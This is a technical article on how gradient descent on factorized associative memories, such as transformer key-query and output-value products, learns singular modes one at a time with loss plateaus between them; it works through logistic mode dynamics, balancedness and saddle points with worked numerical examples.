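# Incremental rank growth when gradient descent learns factorized associative memories

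## Associative memories and their factorized form

An associative memory returns one item when given another that belongs with it, such as a capital when given its country. In work on neural networks, the term usually means a matrix that maps an input item's vector to scores for its possible output items. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) traces the idea back to papers by Steinbuch, Willshaw, Kohonen and others in the 1960s and early 1970s. Interest has returned because large language models recall facts, and their weight matrices are the obvious place to look for those facts.

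A network often trains two matrices and uses only their product as an associative memory, which is then called a factorized memory. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, or loss. When both matrices start close to zero, gradient descent can build up their product one direction at a time, with long stretches in between where the loss is flat. This behaviour is called incremental rank growth, and it is easiest to understand by starting with a memory small enough to write out in full.

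### Three capitals in one matrix

Take France, Japan and the USA, with Paris, Tokyo and Washington. Give each country $x$ an input vector $e_x$ and each capital $y$ an output vector $u_y$, all with $n$ entries, and write $f(x)$ for the capital of $x$. The memory is a sum of outer products, one for each pair:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

The outer product $u e^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i e_j$. We retrieve an answer by multiplying $W$ by the country's vector $e_x$ and choosing the capital whose vector $u_y$ gives the highest score $u_y^\top W e_x$.

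Suppose that the vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two countries' vectors (or any two capitals' vectors) are perpendicular. With $n = 3$, let the countries have the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the capitals $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The three outer products then add up to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

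Multiplying $W$ by Japan's vector gives the middle column, $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Its score is $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$ against Paris, $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$ against Tokyo, and $0$ against Washington, so Tokyo has the highest score. France and the USA work the same way, because $e_x^\top e_{x'}$ is zero for two different countries and so every unwanted term in the sum is zero.

If the vectors are not perpendicular, some of those terms remain. With two pairs of unit vectors and equal weights, the right answer still scores at least as high as the wrong one. Its lead is $(1-a)(1-b)$, which is never negative, where $a$ is the overlap between the capitals and $b$ the overlap between the countries. With three pairs, the memory can return the wrong answer. Suppose France overlaps with both Japan and the USA by 0.6, and Tokyo overlaps with both Paris and Washington by 0.6, while Paris and Washington are perpendicular.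 The query "France" then gives Paris a score of $1 + 0.36 = 1.36$ and Tokyo a score of $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.56$, so the memory returns Tokyo. Cabannes and colleagues draw a case of this kind to explain why a memory of finite size makes mistakes.

Tolerating some interference lets the memory store more pairs. Only $n$ vectors of length $n$ can be mutually perpendicular, but random vectors come close. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) note in *Birth of a Transformer* that the overlap between two random vectors shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that using random vectors can raise the storage capacity from about $n$ pairs to about $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

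Training produces this sum. Bietti and colleagues hold the input and output vectors fixed and train $W$ on the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Every gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of outer products $u_y e_x^\top$, where the weight on each is the gap between the model's probability for $y$ and the true probability. After any number of gradient descent steps, $W$ is therefore a multiple of its starting value plus a weighted sum of these outer products. The loss is also convex in $W$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

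### Where transformers hold such matrices

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each one a vector, updates these vectors layer by layer and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how to break this computation into matrix products, three of which matter here.

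The shortest path from input to output uses only two matrices. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Their product $W_U W_E$ is a table of which token tends to follow which.

The other two products belong to the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a score $x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t$ for every position $s$ up to $t$, where $x_s$ and $x_t$ are the current vectors at the two positions. This has the same form as the retrieval score above, with the key-query product $W_K^\top W_Q$ as the memory. It associates a token with the positions the head should attend to. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one, and the head adds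 the weighted sum of the vectors $W_O W_V x_s$ to the vector at position $t$. The output-value product $W_O W_V$ thus associates a token the head attends to with what the head should add.

These products are large tables with few degrees of freedom. Each has roughly 50,000 rows and as many columns when written out over the whole vocabulary, but *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of notes on the 2021 paper, gives its rank as the width of the head, 64 or 128.

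Bietti and colleagues tested the interpretation of weight matrices as associative memories on a small scale. They generated character sequences from the statistics of a Shakespeare corpus, but gave a few trigger characters in each sequence a fixed successor that changed from one sequence to the next. A model can predict that successor only by looking back at what followed the trigger earlier. Two attention layers can do this, and they wrote down three matrices that would suffice, each as a sum of outer products. The first-layer key matrix pairs every position with the one before it. They then trained a simplified transformer and counted, for each matrix, how many of the intended pairs had the right output scored highest. The matrices learned the intended pairs, although the first-layer matrix learned early positions much faster than late ones. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning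 Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, trained the same three matrices on a similar task with 64 tokens and found that the margins, the differences between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, grew large.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can turn a transformer's matrices into outer-product memories, but it comes from toy tasks and a simplified network. One simplification is directly relevant to rank growth. Bietti and colleagues fixed $W_Q$ to the identity matrix, so a single trained matrix replaced the key-query product, and they note that this "changes the gradient dynamics".

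### Two trained matrices instead of one

A factorized memory is a product $PQ^\top$ in which training adjusts both $P$ and $Q$. Each matrix has $d$ columns, where $d$ is the inner width.

In an attention head, two trained matrices sit between vectors that come from elsewhere in the network. The score of $y$ for input $x$ is $u_y^\top P Q^\top e_x$, where $P$ and $Q^\top$ stand for $W_K^\top$ and $W_Q$, or for $W_O$ and $W_V$. On the direct path from embedding to unembedding, the vectors themselves are trained. Each row of $Q$ is the embedding of one input token, each row of $P$ belongs to one output token, and the score is the inner product of the two rows. This is a special case of the first arrangement in which the fixed vectors are one-hot (a single 1, zeros elsewhere) and therefore orthonormal, so the same mathematics covers both.

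The rank of a product affects what it can express. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so the three-capitals matrix has rank 3. *Little by Little* (2025) describes any weight matrix of rank $m$ as a store of $m$ key-value pairs. A product $PQ^\top$ is a sum of $d$ outer products, one for each pair of columns, so its rank is at most $d$.

The singular value decomposition picks out one such sum in which the pieces do not overlap. It writes a matrix as

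$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the output patterns $a_k$ are orthonormal and so are the input patterns $b_k$. The numbers $\sigma_k$ are the singular values. Let $M^*$ be the target matrix, the matrix of associations that the memory should reproduce. Each term in its decomposition is a mode: an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength. Strengths usually differ, if only because text mentions some things far more often than others. If the target is the three-capitals memory with weight 3 on France, 2 on Japan and 1 on the USA, its singular values are 3, 2 and 1, and each mode is one fact.

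That tidy match between modes and facts is a product of the example. Suppose that the target links Norway to Oslo and Denmark to Copenhagen with strength 1, and each country to its neighbour's capital with strength 0.5. With one-hot vectors the target is

$$M^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its modes have strengths 1.5 and 0.5. The stronger mode links both countries equally to both capitals. Only the weaker one tells them apart. A memory that contains the first mode alone would know that the answer is a Scandinavian capital but not which one, and this is why growth by modes need not mean growth by facts.

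Rank is awkward to track during training because a mode of strength 0.01 counts as much as one of strength 3. A smoother substitute is stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm) divided by the largest squared singular value (the squared spectral norm). Modes of strength 3, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of $14/9 \approx 1.56$. If the last strength shrinks to 0.01, the rank is still 3, but the stable rank falls to 1.44.

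Factorizing loses no expressive power if $d$ is at least the rank of $M^*$, because putting $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,a_k$ into the columns of $P$ and $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,b_k$ into the columns of $Q$ makes the product equal $M^*$ exactly. Bietti and colleagues show that training could plausibly find something similar from a random start. They add to each factor the kind of update that one gradient step would produce, then multiply out. Of the four resulting terms, two nearly vanish and the other two each reproduce the desired pairs, provided that $n$ and $d$ are large enough to keep random vectors nearly perpendicular. A narrower product loses capacity. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) calculates the capacity as a function of the inner width.

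### The same target, a different path

The path to the target is easiest to see under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights follow $dW/dt = -\nabla L(W)$, where $L$ is the loss. For a single weight that starts at zero with loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, the solution is $w(t) = 3(1-e^{-t})$, which rises smoothly and slows as it nears 3.

A whole matrix behaves in the same way if training acts on it directly. Take the squared loss $L = \tfrac12\lVert M^* - W\rVert_F^2$, half the sum of squared errors over all entries, and start at $W = 0$. Gradient flow gives

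$$W(t) = (1 - e^{-t})\, M^* .$$

All modes start growing at once and reach any given fraction of their final strength at the same time, so learning has no stages. The rank jumps immediately to that of $M^*$, and the stable rank never changes.

Now put $PQ^\top$ in place of $W$. The loss has the same minimum value, but gradient flow acts on the factors:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = (M^* - PQ^\top)\,Q, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = (M^* - PQ^\top)^\top P .$$

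Each factor's rate of change is a product that includes the other factor, so if both are zero, neither changes, however large the error. That point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In the smallest example, each factor is a single number and the target is 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(1-pq)^2$. At $p=q=0$ the gradient vanishes and the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to 0.490 at $p=q=0.1$ and rises to 0.510 at $p=0.1$, $q=-0.1$. The unfactorized memory cannot get stuck near a saddle because its loss is convex and has none. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti did find oscillations and spikes in its loss when vectors overlap and steps are large, but competition between stored pairs causes those.

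The initial distance from the saddle depends on the initialization scale $\alpha$, the typical size of the entries of $P$ and $Q$ before training. In the one-number example, $\alpha = 0.01$ could mean $p = q = 0.01$ and a product of 0.0001. The product initially grows at a rate of about 0.0002, while a single directly trained weight of the same size would grow at a rate of about 1, roughly 5,000 times faster, with the same target and error.

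Small factors delay the growth of every mode in a matrix, but stronger modes grow first. This suggests that learning happens in stages, but it doesn't explain what determines their order when modes mix several facts, or why the loss should flatten again after the first mode has been learned, when the factors are no longer small. Early work on transformer memories didn't answer these questions, because Bietti and colleagues left factorized key-query and output-value matrices for future work, as did Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti a year later. Unlike the case that starts at $\alpha = 0.01$ with one number in each factor, a real transformer has many layers that train at once, overlapping vectors and finite steps, so only measurement can show whether its matrices gain rank in stages.

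## How a product of two matrices learns one singular direction at a time

Because the update to each factor contains the other, a mode that is weak in both gets weak updates. Its strength grows roughly in proportion to its current value, very slowly at first and then fast. Modes that are strong in the target grow at a higher rate, and if the initial weights are small enough, they finish growing while the weaker modes are still close to zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived an exact formula for the strength of each mode over time.

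### The two factors and what they conserve

Let $R = M^* - PQ^\top$ be the residual, the part of the target that the memory still lacks. The gradient-flow equations for the two factors then read

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = RQ, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = R^\top P .$$

These equations leave one quantity unchanged. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,P^\top P = Q^\top R^\top P + P^\top R\, Q = \frac{d}{dt}\,Q^\top Q ,$$

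so $P^\top P - Q^\top Q$ keeps its starting value throughout training. This conservation law is called balancedness. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove it for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them, and credit the version for fully linear networks to earlier work by Arora and others. The proof never uses the squared loss. Another differentiable loss would put a different matrix in the place of $R$, and the two derivatives would still agree.

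Balancedness matters most when the initialization is small. For random factors with initialization scale $\alpha$, the entries of $P^\top P - Q^\top Q$ are of order $\alpha^2\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.00003 when $\alpha = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$. They stay that small while $P^\top P$ and $Q^\top Q$ grow to the size of the target's singular values. The two factors must therefore end up with nearly equal strength in each mode $k$, about $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$.

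### One equation for each mode

The matrix equations become easier to read in terms of the target's own patterns. For each mode, with output pattern $a_k$ and input pattern $b_k$, define two vectors of length $d$:

$$\mathbf p_k = P^\top a_k, \qquad \mathbf q_k = Q^\top b_k .$$

The inner product $\mathbf p_j \cdot \mathbf q_k$ is the strength with which the memory currently maps input pattern $k$ to output pattern $j$. Training should bring it to $\sigma_k$ when $j = k$ and to zero otherwise. Gradient flow gives

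$$\frac{d\mathbf p_k}{dt} = (\sigma_k - \mathbf p_k\cdot\mathbf q_k)\,\mathbf q_k \;-\; \sum_{j\ne k} (\mathbf p_k\cdot\mathbf q_j)\,\mathbf q_j ,$$

and the equation for $\mathbf q_k$ is the same with the letters exchanged. Saxe and colleagues describe the leading term as cooperation: $\mathbf p_k$ and $\mathbf q_k$ pull each other into line and make each other longer. They describe the sum as competition, because it pushes the vectors of different modes apart until they are perpendicular.

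Competition is what makes the general problem hard, so they chose a start without any. Suppose that $\mathbf p_k$ and $\mathbf q_k$ both point along a unit vector $r_k$, with lengths $p_k$ and $q_k$, and that the $r_k$ of different modes are perpendicular. Every term in the sum is then zero and remains zero, and the modes evolve independently. The learned strength of a mode is $s_k = p_k q_k$, and it obeys

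$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = (p_k^2 + q_k^2)(\sigma_k - s_k).$$

If the factors are also balanced, $p_k = q_k$ at all times, so $p_k^2 + q_k^2 = 2s_k$ and

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = 2\,s_k\,(\sigma_k - s_k).$$

To solve this, follow the ratio of what the mode has learned to what it still lacks, $s_k/(\sigma_k - s_k)$. Differentiating shows that the ratio grows at the constant rate $2\sigma_k$, so it is a pure exponential. Solving for $s_k$ gives a logistic curve,

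$$s_k(t) = \frac{\sigma_k}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\sigma_k}{s_0} - 1\right)e^{-2\sigma_k t}} ,$$

where $s_0$ is the strength at the start. The mode is half learned when the ratio equals one, which happens at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{s_0} - 1\right).$$

As a direction grows from 10% to 90% of its final strength, the ratio of learned to remaining strength rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This takes $\ln 81/(2\sigma_k) \approx 2.2/\sigma_k$ units of time, regardless of the initial strength.

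The table gives the half-time of each mode for a target with three modes of strength 4, 2 and 1. The interval between 10% and 90% is in brackets. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so a time of 1.90 means 190 steps at a step size of 0.01.

| Strength $\sigma$ | Start $s_0 = 10^{-6}$ | Start $s_0 = 10^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.90 (1.63 to 2.17) | 0.75 (0.47 to 1.02) |
| 2 | 3.63 (3.08 to 4.18) | 1.32 (0.77 to 1.87) |
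| 1 | 6.91 (5.81 to 8.01) | 2.30 (1.20 to 3.40) |

With the smaller initialization, each mode is essentially complete before the next has reached a tenth of its strength. With the larger one, the modes rise in the same order, but the second starts rising before the first has finished, and the third starts before the second has finished. A smaller initialization spreads the half-times apart without slowing any of the rises, and this alone produces distinct stages.

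The starting value $s_0$ must be even smaller when singular values are close together. For singular values 4, 2 and 1, the intervals separate once $s_0$ drops below about $7\times10^{-4}$. For 1.1 and 1, $s_0$ must be below about $4\times10^{-21}$, because the half-time depends on $s_0$ only through its logarithm. *Algorithmic Regularization in Model-free Overparametrized Asymmetric Matrix Factorization* (2022) gives a general version of this condition. If a relative gap $\delta$ separates the strongest modes from the rest, gradient descent needs an initialization of size at most about $\epsilon^{1/\delta}$, ignoring logarithmic terms, to isolate them with error $\epsilon$. A target with many nearly equal singular values will therefore show blurred stages, if any, at practical initialization sizes.

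The stable rank starts at 3 because all three modes begin with the same strength, $10^{-6}$. It falls to almost exactly 1 as the strongest mode outgrows the others, then follows the stages, rising to 1.25 at time 5, when two modes have been learned, and ending at 1.31. A measurement of rank during training can therefore show a drop before the growth begins.

### Why a single matrix has no stages

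The modes of an unfactorized memory $W$, which all grow together, obey

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = \sigma_k - w_k .$$

Their half-time from a zero start is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever $\sigma_k$ is. The factorized equation has the same kind of error term, $\sigma_k - s_k$, but multiplies it by $2s_k$, because each factor's gradient contains the other factor. While a mode is small, its error hardly changes and its strength grows like $s_0e^{2\sigma_k t}$, at a rate proportional to its target strength. At time 1.90, when the strongest mode in the table's left column is half learned, the mode of strength 2 has grown about 2,000-fold but has reached only 0.002. The mode of strength 1 has grown 45-fold, to 0.00005. The strongest mode's target is four times that of the mode of strength 1, but its learned strength is now more than four orders of magnitude larger.

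Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, made the contrast precise. Every half-time goes to infinity as the initial value $s_0$ shrinks to zero, so they measured time in units that grow with the delay. If each factor starts at $e^{-\delta}$, so that $s_0 = e^{-2\delta}$, the unit is $\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the half-time in these units tends to $1/\sigma_k$ and the duration of the rise, $2.2/(\sigma_k\delta)$, tends to zero, so the logistic curves become steps. For $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, the three half-times are 0.275, 0.525 and 1.000 in these units, close to their limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

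Between the steps at $1/\sigma_k$ and $1/\sigma_{k+1}$, the memory contains the $k$ strongest modes at full strength and nothing else. This is the best approximation to $M^*$ among all matrices of rank at most $k$. Gradient descent on the product thus passes through the solutions to a series of harder problems, in which the rank is capped at 1, then 2, then 3, even though the training itself has no cap. The same change of units produces no steps for a single matrix.

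Gidel and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent, which takes finite steps, follows the same sequence from an aligned start if the step size is small compared with $1/\sigma_1$ and with the gaps between neighbouring singular values. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, their conditions allow any step size below 0.125. They also trained a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, on 1,000 synthetic points with 20 coordinates and five underlying components. The total strength of the product's modes rose in near-vertical jumps, one per component, while a single matrix showed no such jumps.

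The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally common, as with one-hot vectors sampled uniformly. (Unequal frequencies change which modes are strong, and therefore the order in which they are learned.) Gidel and colleagues assume only that the input correlations nearly share their principal directions with the associations to be learned. On a scale where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 the worst, they measured a violation of about 0.03 for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet. For the original assumption of uncorrelated inputs, the violation was around 0.7 on all three. The theory is therefore more plausible for real data than its simplest version suggests, although 0.17 is not obviously small and their error bound grows quickly with time.

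The modes can also have a recognizable meaning. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) apply the logistic solution to a memory in which the rows of one factor are word vectors and the rows of the other are context vectors. The target records which words can follow which contexts. In their toy dataset of sentences about organisms, the strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Under the squared loss, the formula implies that the memory learns the broad distinction first. The same happens in the example of Norway and Denmark, where the modes have strengths 1.5 and 0.5. Starting from $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, the memory associates both countries with both capitals by about time 4.7, but the mode that tells them apart is not half learned until 13.1.

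### What happens if one factor starts larger

Factorizing the memory isn't enough to produce stages. The two factors also have to start at similar sizes, and both have to be small. Suppose that $p_k^2 - q_k^2 = \lambda$ for every mode. By balancedness $\lambda$ never changes, and since $(p_k^2+q_k^2)^2 = \lambda^2 + 4s_k^2$, the learned strength obeys

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4s_k^2}\;(\sigma_k - s_k).$$

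When $\lambda = 0$, this is the logistic equation. When $|\lambda|$ is large, the square root is nearly constant, and the equation becomes the single-matrix equation with its rate multiplied by $|\lambda|$. The larger factor hardly changes while the smaller one is learned, so gradient descent is in effect training only one matrix.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the full matrix problem under this kind of imbalance, $P^\top P - Q^\top Q = \lambda I$. The solution replaces the exponents $\sigma_k$ with $\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \lambda^2/4}$. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, an imbalance of $\lambda = 20$ turns these into 10.8, 10.2 and 10.0, so the modes are learned at almost the same time. The paper uses the established terms "rich" for learning in which the factors reorganize in stages and "lazy" for learning in which they barely change. It also shows that a common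 initialization scheme nearly satisfies the imbalance condition in very wide networks, so a real network could have this kind of imbalance from the start. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that imbalance can help optimization, because enough of it guarantees that the loss falls exponentially.

Balancedness holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. When the factors are single numbers $p$ and $q$, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ multiplies $p^2 - q^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, where $r$ is the current error. Small steps therefore shrink the imbalance slightly until the error reaches zero. This agrees with *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), which finds that gradient descent with a step size below the stability limit can settle at an unbalanced solution. For matrices, Du and colleagues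 prove that the imbalance stays small if the step size decreases fast enough during training. In their experiments, the ratio of the two factors' squared norms remained constant even without this decrease. The approximation seems safe for plain gradient descent, but it can fail for other optimizers. For example, *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) finds a different conserved quantity for the Muon optimizer.

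### From a random start to an aligned one

Training starts from random factors because the target's patterns aren't known yet. These factors mix all the patterns together, and $\mathbf p_k$ and $\mathbf q_k$ point in unrelated directions. The equations show how gradient flow aligns them early in training.

While both factors are tiny, every term that contains three of them is negligible, and what remains is

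$$\frac{d\mathbf p_k}{dt} \approx \sigma_k\,\mathbf q_k, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf q_k}{dt} \approx \sigma_k\,\mathbf p_k .$$

Adding the two equations shows that $\mathbf p_k + \mathbf q_k$ grows like $e^{\sigma_k t}$, and subtracting them shows that $\mathbf p_k - \mathbf q_k$ shrinks like $e^{-\sigma_k t}$. The two vectors therefore approach their average and become parallel and equally long, as the solvable case requires. For $\sigma_k = 4$, the difference has shrunk by a factor of 55 relative to the sum by time 0.5. By then, a mode with an effective starting strength of $10^{-6}$ has reached only 0.00005, so the loss has barely changed.

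Competition between modes pushes the weaker ones into unused directions of the $d$-dimensional inner space. Once the strongest mode is complete, $\mathbf p_1$ and $\mathbf q_1$ both have length $\sqrt{\sigma_1}$ and point along some direction $r_1$. For a weaker mode $k$, cooperation makes the part of $\mathbf p_k + \mathbf q_k$ along $r_1$ grow at rate $\sigma_k$, but competition with the finished mode makes it shrink at the larger rate $\sigma_1$, so it decays. The part perpendicular to $r_1$ is not affected by this competition and keeps growing at rate $\sigma_k$.

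This also connects the starting strength $s_0$ in the formula to the initialization scale $\alpha$. A mode grows out of the average of its two random vectors, so its effective starting strength is the squared length of that average, typically about $d\alpha^2/2$. With an inner width of $d = 64$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 0.0032, which is too large to separate modes of strength 4, 2 and 1. They separate once $\alpha$ is below about 0.005. This estimate is rough because the random vectors vary in length and weaker modes have slightly fewer directions available to them.

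Simulations support this account of random starts. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with an inner width of 32 on 32 perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. From small random starts, the modes followed the logistic curves closely, though competition delayed them somewhat. A network with a nonlinear (tanh) inner layer also came close to the curves, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

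*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) named the early sorting "silent alignment" because it happens before the loss appreciably falls. The paper also describes the limits of this effect. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the network must keep changing its directions while the loss is falling, so the two stages are no longer cleanly separated. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that as the initialization scale $\rho$ shrinks, the directions begin to align within a fixed time, but the singular values leave zero only at times of order $\ln(1/\rho)$. A smaller initialization therefore leaves a longer gap between sorting and visible growth. Rhee and colleagues cite a similar 2021 result by Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, in which a few steps from a small random initialization bring the factors close to the target's strongest patterns.

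### An exact solution without alignment

Arguments about early alignment show that stages should appear from random starts, but they don't give the time at which one should stop training to get a memory of a given rank. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, answer this for symmetric factorization, where both factors are the same matrix $U$ and the target $Y$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The loss is $\tfrac14\lVert Y - UU^\top\rVert_F^2$, and the product $Z = UU^\top$ obeys an equation of its own:

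$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = ZY + YZ - 2Z^2 .$$

This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type with a known exact solution. In the coordinates where $Y$ is a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ of positive strengths, it is

$$Z(t) = e^{\Sigma t} Z_0\left[\,I + \Sigma^{-1}\!\left(e^{2\Sigma t} - I\right) Z_0\right]^{-1} e^{\Sigma t} .$$

If $Z_0$ is diagonal, the solution splits into the logistic curves from before. The formula also holds when $Z_0$ is not diagonal, so it covers initializations that mix all the modes and captures the competition between them.

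Min and Vidal use it to find the time windows in which $Z$ is close to the best rank-$k$ approximation of the target. When all modes start aligned at strength $s_0$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the window

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_k}\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\varepsilon s_0} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sigma_{k+1}}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{s_0} .$$

Mode $k$ is nearly complete by the left end of the window, and mode $k+1$ is still negligible at the right end. For strengths 4, 2 and 1 with $s_0 = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the memory is within 0.1 of rank 1 from time 2.36 to 2.88 and within 0.1 of rank 2 from 4.72 to 5.76. From 9.45 onwards it is within 0.1 of the full target. With $s_0 = 10^{-2}$, the left ends of the first two windows come after their right ends, so the theorem does not guarantee a low-rank phase.

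Their main theorem extends this to starts that aren't aligned. The windows have the same form, but the constants are less favourable and get worse the closer the starting matrix is to losing rank. To prove it, they split the exact solution into a block for the $k$ strongest modes and a block for the others. Inside the window, the exponentials in the strong block have grown so large that the starting values hardly affect that block. The exponentials in the weak block are still too small to make up for the tiny starting values, and the terms that mix the two blocks are also small.

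The theorem assumes that the target's nonzero singular values are distinct. If two are equal, their modes grow together and the rank can jump by two. The theorem also assumes that $U$ has at least as many columns as rows, because otherwise the starting matrix $Z_0$ has no inverse. For random starts, it also requires a bound on how close $Z_0$ is to being singular.

When the two factors differ, stacking $P$ on top of $Q$ turns a balanced factorization into a symmetric one, but the matrix that replaces $Y$ then has eigenvalues $-\sigma_k$ as well as $+\sigma_k$, and the theorem doesn't allow negative eigenvalues. These correspond to the differences $\mathbf p_k - \mathbf q_k$, which decay early in training. Min and Vidal leave this case to future work and suggest treating a small random initialization as a slight perturbation of a balanced one.

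Building on Fukumizu's 1998 work, Dominé and colleagues give an exact solution for two different factors, but it requires the imbalance to be a multiple of the identity and the inner width to equal the smaller of the input and output dimensions. *Algorithmic Regularization in Model-free Overparametrized Asymmetric Matrix Factorization* proves that, with high probability, gradient descent with finite steps approaches the principal components in sequence from small random starts, though it gives no exact solution.

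An attention head is far narrower than the table of associations it has to represent, so neither exact solution applies to it directly. The early alignment argument still applies because it only requires unused inner directions. A head of width 64 would add modes in order of strength until it had used all 64 directions. This endpoint is consistent with a result that Saxe and colleagues take from a 1989 analysis by Baldi and Hornik, which is that under the squared loss, the only stable solution for a product of inner width $d$ is the one that contains the $d$ strongest modes of the target.

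## Why the loss stalls between stages

Under the squared loss, a memory of inner width $d$ can settle only at the $d$ strongest modes of its target, but the gradient also vanishes at many other points, all of them saddles. The loss plateaus while training is near one of these saddles. The target's singular values determine the height of each plateau, and its duration depends on both those values and the initialization scale.

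### Where the gradient vanishes

Gradient flow stops when $RQ = 0$ and $R^\top P = 0$. Write $W = PQ^\top$ for the memory. Multiplying the first equation by $P^\top$ and the second by $Q^\top$ gives

$$R\,W^\top = 0, \qquad R^\top W = 0 .$$

Each row of the residual $R$ is therefore perpendicular to every row of the memory $W$, and the same holds for the columns. Because the target is $M^* = W + R$, combining the singular value decompositions of $W$ and $R$ gives that of $M^*$. If the singular values are distinct, $W$ contains some of the target's modes at full strength and $R$ contains the rest. A partly learned mode would appear in both matrices, so it can't be part of a stationary point.

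When the memory keeps the $k$ strongest modes, the loss is

$$L_k = \tfrac12 \sum_{j>k} \sigma_j^2 .$$

For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the loss plateaus at 10.5, 2.5 and 0.5 before ending at 0. Four other combinations of modes are also stationary points. For example, a memory that contains only the mode of strength 2 has a loss of 8.5. Training from small initial weights normally bypasses these points because the stronger modes grow first.

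To see that the plateaus are saddles, take a missing mode $j$ and a unit vector $r$ in the inner space that no completed mode uses. Adding $\varepsilon a_j r^\top$ to $P$ and $\varepsilon b_j r^\top$ to $Q$ adds $\varepsilon^2 a_j b_j^\top$ to the product, and the loss changes by

$$-\sigma_j\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac12\varepsilon^4 ,$$

which is negative for small $\varepsilon$. The way down is very shallow at first. From the plateau at 2.5, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ towards the mode of strength 2 lowers the loss by only 0.02.

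Each of these saddles is also the best solution for a narrower memory. With $d = 1$, the loss can't go below 2.5. Adding columns of zeros to both factors leaves the product unchanged and the gradient at zero, but it creates an unused inner direction through which the memory can improve. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves that stationary points of narrow networks reappear in wider ones for a broad class of architectures, including convolutional networks.

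### How the next mode grows during a plateau

Suppose the $k$ strongest modes are complete. For each remaining mode $j$, consider the parts of $\mathbf p_j$ and $\mathbf q_j$ that lie in unused inner directions. While these parts are small, the residual still contains mode $j$ almost in full, so they follow the same approximate equations as near the origin. Their sum grows like $e^{\sigma_j t}$, and the learned strength $s_j$, which is their product, grows like $e^{2\sigma_j t}$. Mode $k+1$ has the largest remaining $\sigma_j$, so it grows fastest and ends the plateau. While $s_{k+1}$ is small, it reduces the loss by only about $\sigma_{k+1}s_{k+1}$, so most of the mode's growth barely shows in the loss curve.

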